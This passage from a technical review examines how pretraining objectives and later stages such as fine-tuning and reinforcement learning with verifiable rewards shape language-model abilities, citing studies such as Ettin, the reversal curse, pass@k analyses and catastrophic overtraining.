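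One of Delphyne's financial tests, forecasting the next day's trading volume for four funds, comes closer to the missing comparison. Before fine-tuning, every pretrained model did worse than a simple average of past values, which had a squared error of 0.602. The best fine-tuned version of Delphyne reached 0.530, but PatchTST reached 0.534 without pretraining. The test covered only about a week of trading, and PatchTST's architecture differs from Delphyne's.

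The results from Major and colleagues may not hold for much larger models. Their network has only about 1.6 million weights in its Transformer layers, and they pretrained it on about 230 million time steps. The public collection that supplied most of Delphyne's training data has 231 billion observations, about a thousand times as many. Within the range they tested, greater scale didn't improve forecasts. A 24-layer network beat the 8-layer one in only 3 of 21 comparisons, each from a single run, and adding 1.8 million synthetic stretches to the Monash data made forecasts worse more often than better. Major and colleagues leave open whether a far larger collection of real series from many fields would change the outcome.

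## Language models trained with different objectives

Researchers have compared pretraining objectives for language models at a much larger scale than for time series, in one case with up to 2 trillion tokens per model. In several of these studies, they also switched a model from one objective to another partway through training. In some experiments the switch failed to make up for the first objective, while in others the model ended up better than one trained with the final objective throughout.

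### T5 and its gap markers

T5, an early language model from Google, learned by a form of masked prediction. Its developers removed short stretches of text, put a marker in each gap and trained the model to write the missing pieces, each after its marker. If they removed "drags, but I" and "minute" from "The plot drags, but I loved every minute", the correct output was the first marker, "drags, but I", the second marker, "minute" and a closing marker. T5 was therefore never trained on ordinary text without markers, and every output it learned to produce began with one.

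In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found that T5's pretraining objective made the model hard to steer without changing its weights. Their method, prompt tuning, places a short series of vectors before the input and trains only those vectors. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 vectors contains about 410,000 trainable numbers.

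They tried this on eight tests of language understanding with five sizes of T5, and only the smallest and largest worked well. The three middle sizes did worse than the smallest and scored 0% on many tasks because they never learned to write a valid answer. Instead, they copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing. Repeated runs gave nearly the same results, so chance doesn't explain the failures. Adding a marker to the start of every correct answer, to make the answers look more like those in T5's pretraining, helped little.

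The team then trained T5 further to continue a text from its beginning. After 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the original pretraining, prompt tuning worked at all five model sizes. The 11-billion-parameter model had done well even without the extra training and gained only a little from it. Lester and colleagues didn't test whether the same amount of extra gap-filling training would have helped too, but it seems unlikely to have fixed a model that produced no text.

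They also note that full fine-tuning easily overcomes the habit of writing markers. So the pretraining objective limited what a light method could elicit from small and medium-sized models, but didn't stop heavier training from working.

### The best objective depends on the next stage

In a much larger experiment, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested whether the best pretraining objective stays the best after fine-tuning. Their paper, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, combined two objectives with three architectures. In a causal decoder, the design behind most current language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In a non-causal decoder, tokens in the prompt can also draw on later tokens in the prompt. An encoder-decoder, such as T5, processes the prompt with one network and generates the answer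 with another.

They pretrained all six combinations on 168 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 13 billion tokens of mixed tasks phrased as prompts, and tested it on other tasks without giving it examples. Random guessing scores about 33% on the first benchmark and 42% on the second.

| Architecture | Pretraining objective | First benchmark, before fine-tuning | First benchmark, after | Second benchmark, after |
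|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Next-token | 44.2% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Causal decoder | Masked | 37.8% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| Non-causal decoder | Next-token | 43.5% | 48.9% | 54.0% |
| Non-causal decoder | Masked | 37.7% | 51.0% | 55.2% |
| Encoder-decoder | Next-token | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | 34.6% | 51.3% | 60.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the models trained on next-token prediction scored higher than the masked models in every architecture. The masked models' scores at that stage come from halfway through pretraining, but the next-token models were already well ahead at the same point. After fine-tuning, the best model on both benchmarks was the masked encoder-decoder, which had scored lowest before fine-tuning, close to random guessing.

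The reversal doesn't hold for causal decoders, where next-token prediction kept its lead on both benchmarks. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that today's chat assistants would be better if their developers had used masked prediction. The encoder-decoders were also larger, with 11 billion parameters compared with 4.8 billion for the others, although the computation was similar. All the models were trained on equal amounts of text, but the loss covered every token for the next-token causal decoder, about half the tokens for the other two next-token models, and about 18% for the masked models.

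Wang and colleagues also switched objectives after pretraining. They converted a causal decoder to a non-causal one and trained it on masked prediction. This took 30% as many tokens as training such a model from scratch to the same loss. Switching from masked to next-token prediction took 63% as many, or 105 billion tokens instead of 168 billion. Much of what a model learns under one objective is therefore useful for the other, but switching still takes substantial training.

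The benefit after fine-tuning is less clear than the paper suggests. On the second benchmark, a model that switched to masked prediction for 51 billion tokens scored 54.9%, while one that continued with next-token prediction for the same number of tokens scored 52.1%. On the first benchmark, the switched model scored 52.3%, the same as a model that never trained on masked prediction and only became non-causal during fine-tuning.

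In one failed conversion, researchers gave a masked encoder-decoder an empty prompt and trained its decoder on next-token prediction, but it learned more slowly than a new network. This is negative transfer, though the decoder may have been a particularly bad starting point because it had always relied on an encoder's output.

### Ettin: the same training with opposite objectives

The Ettin models give the cleanest comparison of masked prediction and next-token prediction in language. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data, layers and training recipe within each pair. One model learned by masked prediction and could use context on both sides of a token, while the other learned by next-token prediction and could use only earlier tokens. The objective and the attention pattern always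 changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

After about 2 trillion tokens, the team switched each model to the opposite objective and its matching attention pattern, then trained it for up to 50 billion more tokens, about five times as many as earlier work on such conversions used.

The first test was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team fine-tuned every model and searched for good settings for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

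| Parameters | Masked only | Next-token, then masked | Next-token only | Masked, then next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.5 |

The 400-million-parameter masked model scored 2.3 points higher than the converted 1-billion-parameter model, and even the 150-million-parameter masked model scored slightly higher than the converted model. Conversion to masked prediction barely changed the smaller models' scores and lowered those of the two largest.

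More surprisingly, the last column shows that at every size, a model that began with masked prediction and ended with next-token prediction did better than one trained in the opposite order. The first objective, which took up about 98% of training, mattered more on this test than the most recent one.

The second test averaged ten tasks, such as completing passages and answering trivia questions, without any fine-tuning. Here next-token prediction had the advantage.

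| Parameters | Next-token only | Masked, then next-token | Masked only | Next-token, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 36.4 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| 32 million | 38.7 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| 68 million | 41.8 | 42.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 |
| 150 million | 46.2 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| 400 million | 53.1 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| 1 billion | 59.0 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 52.5 |

The 400-million-parameter next-token model averaged 53.1, slightly above the converted 1-billion-parameter model's 52.2. Conversion worked about as well as training on next-token prediction from the start at 68 million parameters, but at 1 billion the converted model scored almost 7 points lower. The difference between the two 1-billion-parameter models also varied widely by task. On school mathematics, which requires writing out an answer, the next-token model scored 32.0% and the converted model 18.9%. On MMLU, a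 multiple-choice exam, the converted model led by 37.0% to 27.0%.

Conversion worked much better for search, which involved finding passages relevant to a query. The 1-billion-parameter next-token model scored 41.70 before conversion and 43.24 after it, almost matching the masked model's 43.35. At 400 million parameters, conversion closed about two-thirds of the gap. The paper's general conclusion that conversion is inferior fits MNLI and text generation much better than search.

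### How much the conversion result shows

The team trained the 1-billion-parameter models on about 667 billion tokens, instead of the 2 trillion used for the others, because it lacked the computing power for the full run. According to a footnote, the conversion of these models was also cut to a third, or about 17 billion tokens. When a 400-million-parameter model is compared with a converted 1-billion-parameter one, the smaller model has therefore seen 2 trillion tokens and the larger one less than 700 billion. The main finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because at 400 million parameters, with full training for both, the masked model led the converted one by 3.7 points on MNLI.

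A more serious limitation is that conversion was short relative to pretraining at every size, from 17 billion tokens after 667 billion to 50 billion after 2 trillion, or about 2.5%. Weller and colleagues chose this imbalance because it resembles how developers adapt models in practice. Their results show that a few percent of extra training often isn't enough to replace the original objective, but they don't show that 50% would fail. Wang and colleagues needed 63% of the original token count just to match the loss when going from masked to next-token prediction, so a gap after 2.5% isn't surprising.

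The Ettin team also tested for gender bias, the closest this study comes to measuring a disposition. The test used sentences about people's jobs with a pronoun missing. The masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the next-token models, though both kinds leaned towards male ones. The objective may therefore affect a model's biases even when the training text is the same. But some of the difference could come from the test method, because the masked models filled the gap directly, while the researchers scored the next-token models by which complete sentence they gave the highest probability.

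### When switching helps

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about conversion. They pretrained 610-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with either masked or next-token prediction. They then continued training both kinds of model with masked prediction and fine-tuned the resulting models on several kinds of task.

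| Extra masked training | Classification, began masked | Classification, began next-token | Question answering, began masked | Question answering, began next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 83.6 | 62.8 | 42.1 |
| 5 billion tokens | 87.1 | 85.4 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| 28 billion tokens | 87.6 | 87.8 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| 52 billion tokens | 87.5 | 88.4 | 67.7 | 66.6 |

After 5 billion tokens, the model that began with next-token prediction was still behind the model that used masked prediction throughout, on both classification and question answering. After 52 billion, it led on classification and had nearly caught up on question answering, where it had started more than 20 points behind. On MNLI, a classification task, it rose from 75.5% to 84.0%, while the other model reached 83.3%.

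The longest conversion used almost as many tokens as Ettin's, but it was about 52% as long as the original pretraining, compared with 2.5% for Ettin's. The two studies are therefore compatible if models that have had more training need more training to convert. Hernandez and colleagues' finding that pretrained weights can settle into a state from which they adapt poorly gives some support to this explanation. Neither conversion study tests it directly, and the obvious test would be to continue Ettin's conversion for several hundred billion tokens.

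Weller and colleagues offer another explanation. Next-token prediction should have an advantage when training is short, because it gets a learning signal from every token, while masked prediction gets one only from the hidden tokens. Results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues support this. Their next-token model led on classification by 73.6 to 68.2 after 2,000 pretraining steps, but by 20,000 steps the masked model was ahead by 85.6 to 82.7. The studies also fine-tuned differently. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after at most 1,000 steps, which probably makes weaknesses left by pretraining more visible.

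They also varied the order of the two objectives within a fixed budget of 42,000 steps. Models trained on next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masked prediction for the rest scored 87.9 on classification, compared with 87.0 for masked prediction alone. These models also scored higher on question answering, 67.8 compared with 62.8, but those scores were noisy. Their 0.3-point lead on search was within the margin of error. With an even split, the question-answering score fell to 59.5, mostly because of one dataset on which results varied widely between fine-tuning runs.

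### A detour that leaves a mark

In the Ettin and Gisserot-Boukhlef experiments, models switched objectives once. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) switched masked models to next-token prediction and then back to masked prediction, to adapt general French and English models to medical text. They trained the smaller French model on 10 billion tokens of medical text during the next-token phase and 1 billion after it. A control used masked prediction throughout, with the same text and schedule.

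On eight French medical tasks, the detour raised the average score of the 150-million-parameter model from 58.9 to 61.6. The original model, without medical training, scored 56.7, so the detour roughly doubled the benefit of that training. The gain was smaller for the 350-million-parameter model, from 63.0 to 64.2, and on eleven English tasks it was 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English model's pretraining data already included medical text, so the model had less to learn.

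They then compared pairs of models layer by layer, as Kornblith and colleagues did with image networks, to find out what the detour had changed inside the network. They measured the divergence between models as 1 minus a similarity score called CKA, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Two models can diverge for reasons that have nothing to do with the objective. The researchers therefore trained two masked models on the same text in the same order, with different random seeds, which changed only details such as which words were hidden. They divided the effect of the detour by this seed noise:

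$$r_\ell = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked A}_\ell)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{masked B}_\ell,\ \text{masked A}_\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, and A and B are the two masked models. A ratio of 1 means the detour changed the layer no more than a new random seed would.

This control is essential because the two masked models diverged from each other by 49.7% overall, nearly as much as the detour model diverged from the masked model (56.5%). The difference is concentrated in the lowest eight of the 22 layers, where the ratio of the detour model's divergence to that between the masked models ranged from 5 to 44. In the higher layers, the ratio was close to 1.

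Further masked training didn't undo the change. The overall divergence varied by only 0.6 points over another 8 billion tokens, nearly as many as in the detour. The detour model also kept some of its practical benefit. It was still 1.3 points ahead on three French tasks after a return to masked prediction half as long as the detour.

To test whether the low layers were responsible for the better scores, the researchers repeated the training with some layers frozen.

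| Training of the smaller French model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked prediction throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour, nothing frozen | 61.6 |
| Detour with layers 0–7 frozen | 59.3 |
| Detour with layers 8–14 frozen | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen only after the detour | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during the detour removed most of the benefit, while freezing the middle layers made little difference. The last row suggests that the useful changes to the low layers were complete by the end of the detour.

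This is good evidence that the low layers have to be free to change, but the researchers didn't run the control of freezing the same layers in a model that used masked prediction throughout. If that also lowered the score by 2 points, the low layers would matter for learning medical French in general, and the result would be weak evidence about the detour. Copying the low layers of the finished detour model into the masked model didn't help. On the task with the largest gap, it lowered the score slightly, presumably because the masked model's other layers had been trained to work with different low layers.

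The leading explanation is again the density of the learning signal. Next-token prediction trains on every token, while the return to masked prediction trained on only 15% of them and may have been too weak to erase the effects of next-token training. The researchers tried the reverse with a small next-token model from Google's Gemma family, training it on masked prediction and then returning it to next-token prediction. The divergence afterward was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the larger French model. That fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in language, data and design, and Touchent and de la Clergerie call the comparison exploratory.

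The detour is a small example of changes from one stage of training persisting through a later stage. However, nothing in the later stage's loss penalised the new low-layer features, so the example is only weak evidence of how hard they would be to remove deliberately.

### The reversal curse

Next-token prediction also trains a model to recall a fact only in the order the text states it. Suppose the only sentence about an invented film in the training text is "The director of *The Glass Orchard* is Mara Venn". A model may learn to answer "Who directed *The Glass Orchard*?" and still fail to say which film Mara Venn directed. Researchers call this the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the prompt, a capable model can usually answer both questions, so the problem is recall from the weights, not logic.

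The reason lies in how the objective breaks up a text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model computes the probability of a text as a product of factors, each the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts only these factors. Because the film's title always comes before the director's name, training raises the probability of "Mara Venn" after the title but never directly trains the model to produce the title after the name. The same probability could be factored in reverse or in any other order, so a model with exactly correct probabilities could be used to answer both who directed the film and which film Mara Venn directed.

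The missing answer may still be recoverable. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{film} \mid \text{director}) \propto p(\text{director} \mid \text{film})\,p(\text{film})$$

Someone with a list of 50,000 films could ask the model for the director of each one and pick the film for which the model gives Mara Venn the highest score. The information is in the weights, but finding the film from the director's name takes a search. In Li and Liu's terms, whether the answer counts as accessible depends on the budget. Most well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, so the problem mainly affects facts that the training text states in only one direction.

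A direct remedy is to also train the model on some of the text in reverse, keeping names intact so they stay readable. The model then practises producing the title after the name. This takes extra computation or leaves less for ordinary text. Fine-tuning on reversed questions about other films would presumably help less, because it teaches the form of the question but doesn't connect this name to this title.

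Masked prediction can train both directions, but how often it does so depends on how much of the text it hides. Suppose the title takes up six tokens and the director's name two. Training on the full reversed question requires an example in which all six title tokens are hidden and both name tokens are visible. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, this happens with probability $0.15^6 \times 0.85^2$, or about once in 120,000 passes over the sentence. With a 40% chance, it happens about once in 680 passes.

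Diffusion language models use a broader version of masked prediction. During training, the hidden share of the text varies at random from almost nothing to everything. To write, the model starts with only hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in an order that need not run from left to right. If the hidden share $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of the required example is

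$$\int_0^1 u^6(1-u)^2\,du = \frac{1}{252}$$

Diffusion therefore trains a model on the reversed question far more often than masking at 15% does, and next-token prediction on the original sentence never does. Diffusion should reduce the reversal curse, but it doesn't guarantee a model will recall every fact equally well in both directions.

The same calculation shows a drawback of the other methods. Next-token prediction trains the model to name the director from the full title on every pass, whereas the other methods spread training over many different gaps. Ettin provides some indirect evidence that this affects recall. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory, the 1-billion-parameter next-token model got 29.3% right. The masked model got 13.1% after it was converted to next-token prediction, even though both were trained on the same text and both could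 now write answers in the ordinary way.

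## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can add to a language model

A model with the reversal curse has memorised a fact but can produce it only when the prompt follows the order of the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on questions and answers makes such knowledge usable. They used invented facts, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. Whether fine-tuning worked depended on how the pretraining text presented the facts.

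### Memorised facts that fine-tuning can't reach

Researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They used a program to write a six-sentence biography of each person. The program picked each sentence from about 50 templates, always gave the facts in the same order, and used the person's name only at the start. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model only on these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which company a named person worked for. They tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also been trained on.

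The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, and after fine-tuning it could answer nearly every question about the first half. It answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over them, also failed.

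Changing the pretraining text made a huge difference.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's features at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe placed just after the name predicted the employer with only around 2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level until the word before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the facts that came before it, for example that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. A question contains only the name, so it lacks those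 cues. When the wording and order of the biographies varied, the name was the only reliable cue, and probes could predict all six facts right after it.

The paper describes extraction in the single-wording case as nearly impossible however one fine-tunes the model, but that may be too strong. All of the fine-tuning trained the model to answer immediately. One could presumably train it to recite the biography before answering, which would supply the missing cues. If so, the knowledge is present but hard to extract. Fine-tuning can also add individual facts, since the model learned the answers it was directly trained on, but it didn't give the model a general way to look up facts by name.

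When pretraining included the questions about half of the people alongside the biographies, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even when each biography had only one wording. Rewriting some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies stayed the same. Masked models did badly even with varied wordings, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date. The web repeats well-known facts in many forms, so the problem with single wordings should mostly affect obscure facts.

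### Counting what a model can reach

A model can't work out an invented person's employer, but it might discover how to solve a mathematics problem by trial and error. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on this kind of discovery. A program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

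Much of the dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, because $1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$.

The ranking of two models by average pass@k can reverse as k increases. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each try. With one try per problem, they score 50% and 1%. With 256 tries, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 92%.

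### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with a few tries, while the models they started from usually did better with dozens or hundreds. The next table follows one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The new problems are olympiad-level and similar to the training problems, and MATH500 is a set of easier competition problems.

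| Training steps | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain the decline at 256 tries, because the researchers trained without one. When they added a small penalty, pass@128 fell further.

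On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 given enough tries. A version trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, a model trained with RLVR solved 20, only one of which its starting model hadn't solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate these results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and a model that guessed 1,000 times would get 63% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very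 unlikely to pass all its tests.

The best argument for this side combines these results with the fact that RLVR can strengthen only solutions that the model samples. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that in many cases reinforcement learning can't succeed unless the base model already covers the desired answers well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence from inside the network, concluding that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final output probabilities and not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

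The limit that Yue and colleagues found doesn't apply to all later training. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, improved its results however many tries it was given. Those solutions contained information from outside the model, whereas RLVR trains a model only on its own attempts and whether each was correct.

The narrowing is also less uniform than the paper suggests. All six reinforcement learning algorithms compared in the paper slightly beat the base model on MATH500 with 256 tries. The base model already scored above 96% there, which left almost no room to show a new ability.

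### The case that it can add abilities

A model's average pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard RLVR makes such losses likely. Training usually samples about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is virtually certain to succeed within 256 tries. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often and may make others harder to sample.

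Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries. When the team trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, accuracy with 256 tries on difficult tests rose above the base model's. The model had only wrong answers to learn from, so the improvement must have come from making those answers less likely.

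Chen and colleagues also report that, after ordinary RLVR, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This is weaker evidence than the rise in average pass@256, because the base model would solve some of these problems if it were sampled again. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256. The comparison of averages doesn't have this flaw, because chance affects both models' averages in the same way.

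Another reply is that mathematics and programming are poor tests of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, because pretraining covers them so heavily. ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning, improved results on artificial reasoning tasks that base models did badly on. Length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Yue and colleagues found that longer training made the narrowing worse. The choice of tasks may matter more.

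In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with models whose entire training they controlled. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

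On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Training on 11 to 14 operations, where the base model occasionally succeeded, raised pass@128 at those lengths and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42%. Much easier or much harder training problems didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and recommend updating the training problems as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable progression of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

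*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening can produce what looks like a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would not have solved the whole problem in any realistic number of tries. This counts as a new ability under Li and Liu's definition of accessible support, which depends on the sampling and search budget.

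I think the best reading of the evidence so far is that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's existing abilities on familiar problems. It can also help the model solve problems slightly beyond those, provided that the model learned the component skills in pretraining. If so, the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

It is less clear whether later training also creates new parts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and a clear link by the end. The paper concludes that RLVR built these reasoning behaviours from scratch. But the features may have already existed without being linked to reasoning, and training may have put them to a new use.

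### How much pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining data on a topic a model needed to transfer its skills there after reinforcement learning. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as stories about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second, and the team varied the second setting's share of the data. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

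One percent is roughly 100 million tokens here, and the experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters. If the number matters, a model pretrained on trillions of tokens could learn the basics of a topic from a tiny fraction of its data.

The missing basics can also come from midtraining. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Spending most of the computation on reinforcement learning worked best for those problems, while a small amount of reinforcement learning was enough for problems with 11 to 14 operations.

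Sometimes the base model lacks a habit. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% and Meta's Llama about 30%.

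Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35%, so the improvement came from the habits rather than the extra length.

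Changing the pretraining data also worked. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and after reinforcement learning it performed about as well as Qwen. A control text of the same size and format, but with few such habits, helped little. At least for this game, a very small amount of text by pretraining standards removed an important difference between the two base models.

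### Can later examples make up for missing data?

Broader reasoning ability seems harder to add late. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, which included some mathematics and code. For the others, worked questions and answers made up 20% of the data. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on worked solutions. The scores below are averages over several kinds of test. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns can't be compared.

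| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice as many fine-tuning examples | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Even with twice the fine-tuning examples, the model without reasoning data still scored below the weakest of the others. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained on both sets did no better than the one pretrained on the large set alone, but after fine-tuning it scored 4 points higher. Tests of the base model may therefore miss some effects of pretraining data.

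Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for the missing reasoning data. One doubling isn't enough to establish that, because the pretraining mixture contained about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data and the baseline never received close to that amount later. Similarly, in Ettin's conversion between objectives, a short second stage didn't replace a long first one. Extra examples don't always help, though. When the team doubled the fine-tuning data for another model with examples of mixed quality, its average score barely changed and its mathematics score fell from 28.4 to 23.5.

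The advantage remained after reinforcement learning. The model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7 over eight tests, against 37.9 for the baseline. On the four mathematics tests used both before and after reinforcement learning, the gap shrank slightly, from about 22 points to 19, although the paper describes it as widening at every stage. Reinforcement learning therefore helped the weaker model at least as much in mathematics, but that model still scored far lower.

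### When longer pretraining makes later training harder

More pretraining usually gives a better base model, but it can also make the model lose more performance during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They trained each version to follow instructions and separately tuned its learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

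Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on several general tests, roughly as good as a version that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining. (Chen and colleagues use "overtraining" for something else, continued reinforcement learning on problems that a model can already solve.)

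To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning also damaged these models more. Smaller fine-tuning updates reduced the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

Hernandez and colleagues described ossification, in which pretrained weights adapt poorly to new data. Here, by contrast, the weights change readily but the model loses more of its earlier abilities, so long pretraining doesn't necessarily make those abilities more durable.

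The amount of data may not be the only cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate as pretraining goes on, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, think this reduction is responsible. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell near the end. When it fell, the damage from fine-tuning rose steeply and the model became sharper (the opposite of flat). Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, and longer pretraining still made them more fragile, although a longer run also includes more updates at low rates.

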